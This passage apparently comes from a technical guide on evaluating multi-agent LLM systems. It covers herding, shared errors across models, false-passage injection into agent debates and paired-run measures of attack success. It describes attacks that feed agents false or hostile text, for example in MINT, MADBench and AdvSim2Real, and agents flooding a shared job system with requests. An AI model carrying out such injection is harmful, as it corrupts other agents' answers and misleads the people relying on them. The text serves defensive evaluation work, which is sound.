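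All three of the main measures use counts of recommendations. A song's market share is its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. Let *p*(*i*) be the share of song *i* in an influence world and *q*(*i*) its share in the independent world. The divergence of the influence world from independent judgment is

*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) log [*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two worlds have identical shares. Hashemi and colleagues added half a recommendation to every song's count, because a song that nobody recommended in the independent world could otherwise make the result infinite.

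Unpredictability measures how far the influence worlds differ from one another. For each song, take the difference in its share between two worlds, ignoring the sign, and average over all pairs of worlds. Then average over the songs. With *K* songs and *M* pairs of worlds *j* and *k*,

*U* = (1/*K*) Σᵢ (1/*M*) Σⱼₖ |*p*ⱼ(*i*) − *p*ₖ(*i*)|.

Eight worlds give 28 pairs. Groups that choose independently still differ a little by chance, so Hashemi and colleagues also split the independent world at random into two groups of 720, the size of an influence world, and compared them. They repeated the split 1,000 times and used the average difference as the baseline.

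For self-correction, they divided each influence world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half. They ranked the songs by their counts in each half and calculated how well each ranking matched the one from the independent world. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two rank correlations, self-correction is

Δρ = ρ₂ − ρ₁.

A positive value means that later agents came closer to what the population prefers when left alone.

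A group can score high on divergence and low on unpredictability. Suppose there are only two songs, and independent agents split their recommendations equally between them. In one influence world the first song gets 80 percent, and in another the second song does. Each world has a divergence of 0.19 (with natural logarithms), and the unpredictability is 0.6. If the first song had won 80 percent in both worlds, the divergence would still be 0.19 but the unpredictability would be zero. When worlds favor different songs, it suggests that early choices decided which song won. If many worlds all shift toward the same song, they have a common cause, which could be an attacker or a bias that all the agents share.

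### What the 13 models did

Every model herded under both weak and strong influence, with its recommendations moving further from its independent choices than chance would explain. The eight non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem, moved 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Listing popular titles first increased the divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

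Recommendations also differed more between worlds under strong influence. Unpredictability averaged 0.0239 across the 13 models, compared with 0.0028 for independent agents. With 48 songs, multiplying these figures by 24 gives the fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to go to different songs to match another world's, which is about 57 percent under strong influence and 7 percent for independent agents. Each model's eight strong-influence worlds had the same songs and instructions, and none contained an attacker.

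Much of the difference comes from the first few agents. Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's success in an influence world. The first was its share in the independent world. The second was its share among the first 30 agents in that influence world, which they used to predict its share among all later agents. The table gives the correlations for people and some models.

| Population | Independent share, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent share, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
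|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| Reasoning models, mean | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Non-reasoning models, mean | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents almost completely determined the final ranking in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, and the songs' independent appeal hardly mattered. GPT-5 under weak influence was the only case in which independent appeal predicted the final ranking better than the first 30 agents did.

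Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 1.0 to 0.7 in the non-reasoning models, and the mean divergence rose slightly instead of falling. Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four reduced the mean divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75, and every model improved. Unpredictability fell much less, from 0.0239 to 0.0201.

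More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the models by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores on several kinds of task. The rank correlation between the index and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation just missed statistical significance. The index's correlation with unpredictability, measured relative to each model's own baseline, was about −0.7 in both conditions. The reasoning models also had much higher index scores on average, so these results cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability. The trend suggests newer models would herd less on this task. Hashemi and colleagues expect the same, but warn that harder tasks, direct communication or rewards for conforming could make models more susceptible again.

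Greater resistance to herding did not reliably lead to self-correction. In the human data, the later half of the downloads matched independent preferences better than the earlier half in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the models, it rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. Longer runs might have shown some correction. Even so, an investigator should not assume that an attacker is responsible when a group fails to return to its members' own judgment over hundreds of turns.

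### How far the comparison with people goes

The models' mean divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. All 13 models scored higher than people on unpredictability under weak influence, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower than people under strong influence.

These ratios do not mean that models are nine times as conformist as people, because the two groups had different tasks. People listened to as many songs as they liked and downloaded the ones they wanted. The agents read lyrics, always tried four songs and recommended songs to others. Downloading a song can be a matter of personal taste, but recommending one is partly a guess about what other people will like, and popularity is reasonable evidence of that. The layout also differed in the weak-influence condition, where people saw the songs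 in a grid and the agents saw a list.

One of the differences probably makes the models look better than they should compared with people. People tended to pick songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most of the models barely did, so some of the apparent herding among people under strong influence may have been a habit of choosing from the top. Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say a proper comparison would need people to do the agents' task. The comparisons among models do not have this problem, since all 13 did the same task.

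### Facts that only one agent holds

The experiment shows that groups depart from their members' independent judgment, but not that they become less accurate, because song recommendations have no right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which one option is better.

The test uses hidden profiles, a type of problem psychologists devised to study human committees. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, A and B. All four know the same three points in A's favour, and each also knows a different point in B's favour. Each agent prefers A because it knows three points for A and only one for B. Together they know three points for A and four for B, so B is the better choice, but they can discover this only by telling one another their separate points about B.

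Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this type about hiring, investment and buying property. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option about 85 percent of the time in groups running on Claude Mythos 5, and between 17 and 36 percent of the time in groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100 percent of the time.

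The solo score shows that the models could weigh the facts, so the facts either did not reach the other agents or did not persuade them. Most of the groups scored below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss, although tied votes counted against them.

A group can score low without herding. In the example about A and B, all four agents prefer A before anyone speaks, so they would choose A unanimously even if they never communicated. The agents may have kept their own facts to themselves, or they may have shared them and then deferred to the majority, and only deferring is herding. An evaluator can tell which happened by taking a vote before the discussion and checking the transcript for the facts that only one agent had. The remedy depends on which happened, but making agents more sceptical of each other in general is a poor one. Anthropic, which also tested how well agents notice an unreliable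 source, points out that agents who trust others less would be even harder to persuade with a fact that only one member knows.

### Influence that the network does not show

Liu and colleagues tested how attention width, which sets how strongly agents favour the most prominent sources, affects groups of 24 agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. Each agent had a different clue to a hidden-profile problem, and one prominent agent confidently held the wrong answer. A formula calculated from the message record how much influence each agent should have on each reader. The software then showed the reader only the agents that accounted for 90 percent of that influence.

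The group followed the misleading agent when the width was narrow. Widening it on the same network raised the fraction of correct group answers by 0.64. The group did not collapse when the experimenters removed that agent. Groups of 8, 16 and 24 agents failed in the same way, so adding agents did not protect them.

The main weakness of this experiment is that Liu and colleagues set the influence by formula and chose where to put the wrong agent, so it shows what happens when influence is concentrated on a mistaken source, but not how often that occurs in an ordinary system. In a separate test on numerical estimates, where agents kept some weight on their starting beliefs, the weighted average predicted by their theory explained 74 percent of the variation in the groups' actual estimates, which is good support for that formula under those conditions.

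In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured how a single agent responds to others. They showed Mistral 7B a political post, told it that *m* of the *k* accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share the post. They asked 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k* to estimate the probability *f*(*m*, *k*) that it would say yes.

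In the simulated network, an agent that declines gets another chance each time one more of its contacts shares the post. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) … (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

For example, an agent might share a post with probability 0.1 after one contact has shared it, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three. It is more likely to refuse than to share each time, but the probability that it has shared the post by the third exposure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent.

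Baumann and Starnini used these probabilities to predict how far posts would spread among 1,000 agents, and the predictions closely matched full simulations in which a language model made every decision. Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the fraction of them that had shared it. An agent shared a post at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it. When 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, it shared the post between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that used only the fraction were often badly wrong, and in one sparse network they failed to predict a cascade that reached most of the agents.

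With this method, an evaluator could predict how far a claim should spread among honest agents before running the group. It worked here partly because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. Predicting the behavior of agents that read arguments or remember earlier discussions would take many more measurements, and even this simple case took about two million queries per post. Baumann and Starnini also tested only one model and four posts. Near the tipping point, where slightly more initial sharers produce a far larger cascade, even an accurate prediction is of little use for judging a single run. Some simulated cascades near that point died out, while others with the same number of initial sharers took over the network.

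### Small groups and large groups

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that a larger group can be much more predictable than a small one without being any closer to its members' own preferences. Their agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words. A pair gained points if the words matched and lost points otherwise, and each agent remembered its last five meetings. Neither word was correct, but the group usually settled on one.

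Running thousands of language models would have cost too much, so Flint and colleagues made tables of the probability of each word for every possible memory. Simulated agents then chose words from those tables, and the researchers checked the results against live models. The four models they used, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, are all fairly old by now.

GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African". Groups of three agents that reached agreement settled on "African" 59.9 percent of the time. This rose to 72.0 percent for groups of ten, 98.1 percent for groups of 100, and practically 100 percent for groups of 1,000. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A Llama agent on its own favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending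 on the model and the words.

In these simulations, the models' ordinary responses to their recent meetings were enough to make a thousand agents reach the same strange conclusion in every run. An investigator who saw this might suspect that someone was steering them. A test on ten agents would not have revealed this consistency, because groups of ten still reached the other conclusion in more than a quarter of runs.

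Larger groups are not always more predictable. The worlds in the song experiment had 720 agents and still ended up with very different results, likely because the recommendation counts preserved every early choice, whereas Flint and colleagues' agents remembered only their last five meetings. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that, in groups of 20 to 500 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly as groups got larger, while the agents' own biases had less effect. Evaluators therefore need to test a system with the group size and kind of memory it will have in use.

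### The baseline and the number of runs

Before attributing a result to herding, an evaluator needs a baseline in which agents have the same model, instructions and task but cannot see one another's outputs. If the agents in the group answer several times, the baseline agents should too.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss contested questions, such as whether to increase immigration, for ten rounds. For comparison, they also ran the same agents alone, each reading only its own earlier replies. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When every agent could read all the others, the variance of their opinions fell from 0.573 to 0.075. When they worked alone, it still fell to 0.324, so half of the lost diversity would have disappeared without any communication. An evaluator who compared only the first and last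 rounds would have attributed the whole loss to the discussion. The discussion did have an effect, since groups ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 comparisons.

One run of each condition is not enough, because even a single agent gives different results when it repeats a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 problems. Depending on the agent, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory remove the randomness, did not remove the variation. If scores have a standard deviation of σ and the evaluator wants to detect a difference of *d* between two conditions, a common rule of thumb is that each condition needs about

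16 σ² / *d*²

runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of Bjarnason and colleagues' results, detecting a difference of two points takes 9 runs of each condition, and detecting one point takes 36.

Newer models also vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed identical simulated data several times and had to reach a yes-or-no conclusion each time. For the three newer models, two runs on the same data disagreed 12 to 20 percent of the time.

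Groups can magnify such differences. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network three times, each with a different random seed that also changed the agents' starting opinions. Only 8 of the 36 combinations produced the same broad type of outcome, such as complete consensus or lasting disagreement, in all three runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) treats the variation between its 30 runs of a simulated web forum as a result to report rather than noise to average away. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), estimates of how much runs differ became steadily more precise as the number of runs rose from three to six.

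The number of clean runs an evaluator needs depends on the question. The simplest question is whether influence moves groups in a particular direction, such as away from the answer that independent agents prefer. If influence had no effect, each run would be equally likely to move either way, and three runs would all move in the suspected direction one time in 8. Five runs would do so only one time in 32, so five is a sensible minimum.

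Estimating how often honest groups go wrong takes more runs. In the Larch example where agents answer in turn, 15.5 percent of honest groups end in a wrong herd. Eight runs with no attacker would therefore contain no wrong herd 26 percent of the time, and the evaluator might then conclude that only an attacker could produce one.

An investigator can also check whether one suspicious run is unusual by ranking it with *n* clean runs according to how far each is from independent judgment. If the suspicious run is honest too, it is as likely as any other to rank first, with a probability of 1/(*n* + 1).

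| Clean runs | Chance that all move in the suspected direction by luck | Chance that none ends in a wrong herd, if 15.5 percent do on average | Chance that one more honest run is the most extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 60% | 25% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 26% | 11% |
| 19 | less than 0.001% | 4% | 5% |
| 30 | less than 0.001% | 0.6% | 3% |

Hashemi and colleagues showed with eight worlds that influence changes what a population recommends. Eight are too few to call a ninth world suspicious, because an honest ninth world would be the most extreme one time in nine. With 19 honest worlds for comparison, an honest 20th would be the most extreme one time in 20.

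The agents must influence one another in the clean runs used for this comparison. In the song experiment, two independent groups typically differed in 7 percent of their recommendations, while two honest groups under strong influence differed in 57 percent. If the independent groups were the baseline, nearly every honest group under strong influence would look tampered with.

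## Separating spread from shared errors and bad sources

Even without an attacker, agents can agree on a wrong answer because they copied one agent's mistake, made the same mistake separately, or all read the same bad source. Only copying spreads the wrong answer from agent to agent. Telling the agents to rely less on one another might reduce copying, but it wouldn't correct an out-of-date source.

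### A baseline with the same inputs

An exposure-matched baseline isolates the effect of communication. Like the baseline for herding, it uses agents that cannot see one another's answers, but these silent agents must also read the same documents as the group. The evaluator takes a majority vote among them and compares its error rate with the group's. A shared misreading or a bad page affects the silent agents too, so a difference between the two rates points to communication. If one agent in a group of three has read a false page, one of the three silent agents must read it as well. Otherwise the evaluator will mistake errors caused by the page for an effect of communication.

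Becker and colleagues used this baseline to judge their debates. They took 1,142 questions from three existing tests. Some asked which word fills a gap in a sentence, some asked whether most people would consider an action ethical, and the rest were factual questions that took several steps to answer. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a false fact that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda. The resulting 10,278 passages make up the MINT dataset.

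To test whether a passage could harm an agent just by being long or distracting, Becker and colleagues also tried four other kinds: a true passage about the question, a true passage from Wikipedia about something else, a false passage written for a different question, and filler with no content. Only false passages about the question consistently lowered a single agent's accuracy. True passages about the question raised it. The other three kinds changed it by at most 6 percentage points, except that GLM-4.7-Flash lost 19 points on the ethics questions when it read an irrelevant false passage. The eight styles made little difference, each changing the odds of an error by at most about a third compared with the plain false fact. An agent's belief in a false claim is therefore poor evidence that someone crafted the claim to persuade.

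For the debates, Becker and colleagues kept only the plain false facts that two other models both judged to support a wrong answer. For the factual and ethics questions, both models also had to judge that the passage contradicted the right answer. This left 98 factual questions, 114 ethics questions and 183 gap-filling questions. The remaining passages were especially harmful, lowering a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points on the ethics questions, 29 to 48 on the gap-filling questions and 13 to 21 on the factual ones.

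None, one, two or all three of the agents in a debate then read the same false passage. Each cell in the table gives two percentages of correct answers, the first for three agents that did not communicate and the second for three agents that debated and then voted.

| Model and task | None read it | One read it | Two read it | All three read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual | 53 / 51 | 52 / 48 | 38 / 37 | 31 / 37 |
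| Llama-3.3-70B, ethics | 89 / 90 | 88 / 81 | 35 / 56 | 32 / 43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gap-filling | 85 / 83 | 82 / 74 | 66 / 59 | 59 / 52 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, factual | 46 / 48 | 39 / 39 | 14 / 34 | 9 / 27 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, ethics | 89 / 88 | 85 / 78 | 39 / 60 | 20 / 44 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, gap-filling | 85 / 87 | 78 / 75 | 47 / 61 | 40 / 46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, factual | 52 / 54 | 48 / 48 | 24 / 38 | 19 / 30 |
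| GPT-OSS-120B, ethics | 87 / 89 | 85 / 73 | 39 / 53 | 30 / 43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, gap-filling | 81 / 85 | 80 / 74 | 47 / 59 | 38 / 48 |

When one of three agents had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the silent-vote baseline. On the ethics questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, and 15 to 20 points worse when the last speaker's answer decided the outcome. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, debate was right 73 percent of the time on these questions. That looks robust next to the 32 percent for a single agent that had read the passage, but three agents with the same exposure as the debaters were right 85 percent of the time when they voted without debating. In a silent vote, the two agents that have not read the passage usually outvote the third, whereas debate gives the third a chance to persuade one of them.

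When two or three agents had read the passage, debate usually helped, by up to 24 points with voting and 29 points when the last speaker decided. Llama-3.3-70B benefited less consistently, and debate made it worse on the gap-filling questions. One possible reason debate helped is that when two agents have read the passage, the third will probably lose a silent vote but can argue for the right answer in a debate. That doesn't explain the improvement when all three have read it, since none of them has clean information. The baseline matched the agents' exposure, but each silent agent answered once while the debating agents had at least three turns, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question.

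### Dissent and speaking order

Becker and colleagues found no sign that one exposed agent did harm because its false claim was unusually persuasive. They looked at agents that had not read the passage and disagreed with another agent after the first turn. On the ethics questions, such an agent switched to the exposed agent's answer 20 to 25 percent of the time, compared with 48 to 50 percent when the other agent was also unexposed. The exposed agent was also less persuasive on the other tasks, though the difference was not always statistically clear. Part of the gap arose because an unexposed agent that disagreed was usually right. Between the second and third turns, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness.

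The exposed agent influenced its peers because it disagreed so often, 50 to 93 percent of the time with any given peer, compared with 7 to 39 percent for an unexposed agent. If an exposed agent disagrees 70 percent of the time and wins over its peer in 22 percent of those cases, it converts its peer about 15 percent of the time. An unexposed agent that disagrees 10 percent of the time and succeeds in 49 percent of those cases converts its peer only about 5 percent of the time, even though it is more than twice as persuasive when it disagrees.

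Speaking order also affected how often the exposed agent's answer spread. Other agents adopted it in 24 to 62 percent of disagreements when that agent spoke last in each turn, but in at most 17 percent when it spoke first. Each agent received the current draft of the solution with instructions to improve it, so the last speaker's answer was probably the starting point for the next turn.

In an earlier set of debates, the exposed agent always spoke last. On the factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B agents seemed to adopt its answer more often than an unexposed agent's, by 60 and 45 points respectively. This apparent advantage disappeared when Becker and colleagues varied the exposed agent's place in the speaking order. An investigator who only counts how many peers each agent converted could therefore suspect an honest agent that happened to speak last.

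### A one-sentence warning

Becker and colleagues also added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information might be unreliable and should be checked against the task and the agent's own knowledge. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points with voting and 28 points when the last speaker decided. When only one agent had read it, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points in some combinations and made little difference in others. In the voting debates, the warning did not measurably lower accuracy when the passage was true or when there was no passage, so an operator can use it without knowing which sources are bad.

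Adding a fourth agent to check the discussion was less useful. It listed unsupported claims just before the vote, which changed 2 to 25 percent of final answers but never raised accuracy.

These results all come from three open-weight models, and every agent in a debate ran on the same one. The selection of passages also exaggerates the harm a typical false page would do. On the ethics and gap-filling questions, the passages that Becker and colleagues left out of the debates did only a third to a seventh as much damage to a single agent. Two of the tested models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash, were also the judges that selected the passages, although a check using only the judge not being tested gave similar results.

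### When separate agents make the same mistake

Silent agents can agree on a wrong answer even when no one has given them a false page. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often this happens with 15 open-weight models from five families. They asked pairs of models to judge the same claims separately, and counted a false agreement whenever both accepted a false one. If the two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of false agreement is

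*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20 percent of false claims. Two independent models would both accept a given false claim 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' answers, the rate doubles to 8 percent. In their data, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3 percent of false claims.

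Combining models from different families helped surprisingly little when Gorbett and colleagues tested it with simple classifiers that read a model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 instead of 0.36), but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A model from a different family may make mistakes that are more independent but also more frequent.

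An evaluator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about a claim and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. This check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. The check found 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and models.

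Shared errors also occur in larger and newer groups of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than chance predicts.

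More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance, and the rate was higher for more accurate pairs. Some of this agreement may come from flawed questions, which *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) includes among the possible explanations for confident errors that models share. If a question's official answer is wrong, models that answer correctly will all appear to make the same mistake.

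Correlations between pairs of models can also underestimate how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from about 3 to 8 percent, and the models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer.

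The effective sample size, introduced earlier to describe groups that communicate, can also describe groups that do not. If *k* models have equal error rates and an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

models would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models that were judging the same items. By this formula, they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

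Agents that run on the same model can make very similar choices even when they have many options. Anthropic describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs cannot copy one another, so the repeated title is good evidence of a tendency that comes from the model or its instructions. In another test, more than half of a group asked to make something impressive built either ray tracers (programs that simulate light) or compilers that can compile themselves. This is weaker evidence of such a tendency because those agents could communicate.

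Similar choices can even resemble an attack. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Many of them set up programs that sent requests up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. An operator looking only at the traffic might suspect that someone was trying to shut the system down.

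### Splitting a group's error rate

Becker and colleagues' results make it possible to divide a group's error rate into parts. For example, in the GPT-OSS-120B debates on ethics questions where one of the three agents had read a false passage, 26.9 percent of the answers were wrong after the vote.

A single agent that had not read the passage was wrong 13.7 percent of the time. If three such agents made independent errors, at least two of them would be wrong with probability

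3 × 0.137² × 0.863 + 0.137³ ≈ 5.1 percent.

Three silent agents without the passage were wrong 13.2 percent of the time, and shared error accounted for 8.1 points of that. When one of the silent agents read the passage, the error rate rose to 15.2 percent, and when the agents could also talk, it rose to 26.9 percent.

| Part of the error rate | How to calculate it | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
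| Individual error | Majority vote of three agents with independent errors | 5.1 |
| Shared error | Silent agents without the passage, minus individual error | 8.1 |
| False passage | Silent agents with one exposed, minus silent agents with none exposed | 2.0 |
| Communication | Debate with one exposed agent, minus silent agents with one exposed | 11.7 |
| Total | | 26.9 |

Communication was the largest part, but it did harm only because one agent had something false to pass on. Without the false passage, the debating agents made slightly fewer errors than the silent ones, so an evaluator who measured the effect of communication in groups with good sources would have concluded that it was harmless.

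The shared part includes questions that are hard for every agent and questions whose official answer is doubtful. The 2.0 points for the passage amount to only about two of the 114 questions and could easily be chance. The communication part is more certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 17 points. None of the four parts depends on who wrote the passage or why.

### How errors change along a chain

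In a pipeline, later agents rewrite what earlier agents produced, so a false claim can also change or disappear. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B, on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new answer. The researchers split every answer into factual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that lacked support. The score combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgment.

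Jamshidi and colleagues found that the average score in three-agent chains fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. They also matched claims between consecutive answers to track changes. The next agent corrected a false claim in 35.2 percent of cases, weakened one in 19.4 percent, and deleted one in 11.4 percent. It left a false claim unchanged in 21.3 percent and made one worse in 7.3 percent. In most of the remaining cases, it damaged or needlessly removed a true claim. Corrections were more common at the second handover than at the first, and false claims got worse less often.

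These figures suggest that honest chains usually reduce errors, but they do not show how much of the reduction comes from communication. Llama-3-70B's average score across the main experiment matches the average for the last agent in three-agent chains to six decimal places. The other models' averages fit the same pattern, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and Llama-3-70B always went third. The score might have fallen simply because Llama-3-70B makes fewer unsupported claims.

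When Jamshidi and colleagues had a single model revise its own answer, the score fell from 0.418 to 0.371, so rewriting helps even when no other agent is involved. They also tried the three models in different orders. GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last, compared with about 0.418 when it came first. Earlier drafts therefore seem to help a later agent, but by less than the fall from 0.42 to 0.27 suggests.

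Despite this improvement, factual accuracy, which Jamshidi and colleagues measured separately, fell from 78.9 to 76.9 percent along the three-agent chains, partly because agents lost true claims while removing doubtful ones. The topics were also ones on which language models are reliable, so a later agent could often correct a mistake without looking anything up. The coder in the Larch pipeline could not do that, because only the project's documentation gives the required version. False claims would probably survive more often in a pipeline of that kind.

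## Measuring what an attacker adds

A group of agents under attack still makes the mistakes it would have made anyway. If it gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, the attacker may have caused some of those mistakes, while the rest come from misreadings, shared errors or honest herding. To estimate how many the attacker caused, an evaluator has to know how the same group would have done on the same questions without the attacker.

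### Paired runs

The simplest attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, uses this rate and counts an attack as successful if the agent breaks one of the task's security rules. This rate is reasonable when honest agents almost never break the rule, but it works badly when the attacker only wants a wrong answer, because honest groups often give wrong answers too.

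Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, a set of security tests for debates among agents, run every task twice, once with an attacker and once without. The clean run and the attacked run have the same task, starting files, model, random seed and number of rounds. The attack success rate is then

(tasks right in the clean run and wrong in the attacked run) / (tasks right in the clean run).

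Tasks that the clean run got wrong don't count, since they cannot show that the attack caused the error.

Suppose a group gets 70 questions out of 100 right in the clean run. In the attacked run, it gets 14 of those 70 wrong and 4 of the other 30 right. That makes 40 wrong answers in total, so a rate that counts every wrong answer is 40 percent. The paired rate is 14/70, or 20 percent.

### An attack that does nothing

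The paired rate still counts chance errors as successful attacks. Suppose a group has an 80 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and runs are independent. Out of 100 questions, the clean run gets about 80 right, and a second run gets about 16 of those 80 wrong by chance. If the second run is the attacked one, an attack that does nothing appears to succeed on 16 of the 80 counted questions, or 20 percent. The second run also gets right about 16 of the 20 questions that the clean run got wrong, so overall accuracy stays at about 80 percent, but the paired rate leaves those questions out.

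Using the same random seed does not solve this. Coding agents' results varied even at temperature zero in the experiments described earlier, and MADBench's debating agents ran at temperature 0.5. Once an attacker changes one message, the other agents read different text, so the same seed no longer produces the same choices.

The size of the error depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If *p* is the group's chance of getting a particular task right, the false success rate is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all tasks, divided by the average of *p*. This rate is 20 percent if *p* is 0.8 for every task, 15 percent if *p* is 1 for half the tasks and 0.6 for the other half, and zero if *p* is 1 for 80 percent of the tasks and 0 for the rest. Average accuracy is 80 percent in all three cases, so an evaluator cannot work out the false success rate from accuracy alone.

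The remedy is to do a second clean run and score it as if it were the attacked one. If 20 percent of the counted tasks go wrong in the second clean run and 45 percent in the attacked run, the attacker accounts for 25 percentage points. The attack therefore spoils about 31 percent (25/80) of the answers that would otherwise have been right.

A less demanding check is to count changes in both directions. If an attack has no effect, about as many answers should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) compares 9,449 pairs of runs in which a single web agent did the same task with and without hostile text in what it read. The agent did well in both runs in 48.9 percent of pairs and badly in both in 16.6 percent. It did worse with the hostile text in 29.1 percent, going from good to bad, and better in 5.5 percent, going from bad to good. The attack's paired success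 rate is 37 percent, which is the 29.1 percent that went from good to bad divided by the 78.0 percent in which the agent did well without the hostile text.

The 5.5 percent is a measure of random variation, since an attacker has no reason to improve the agent's work. It is probably too low, because an effective attack also prevents some lucky recoveries. Chance therefore explains at least 7 of the 37 points. The scoring also matters, because in 13.4 percent of the changes from good to bad, the agent took the same actions in both runs and only its final message differed.

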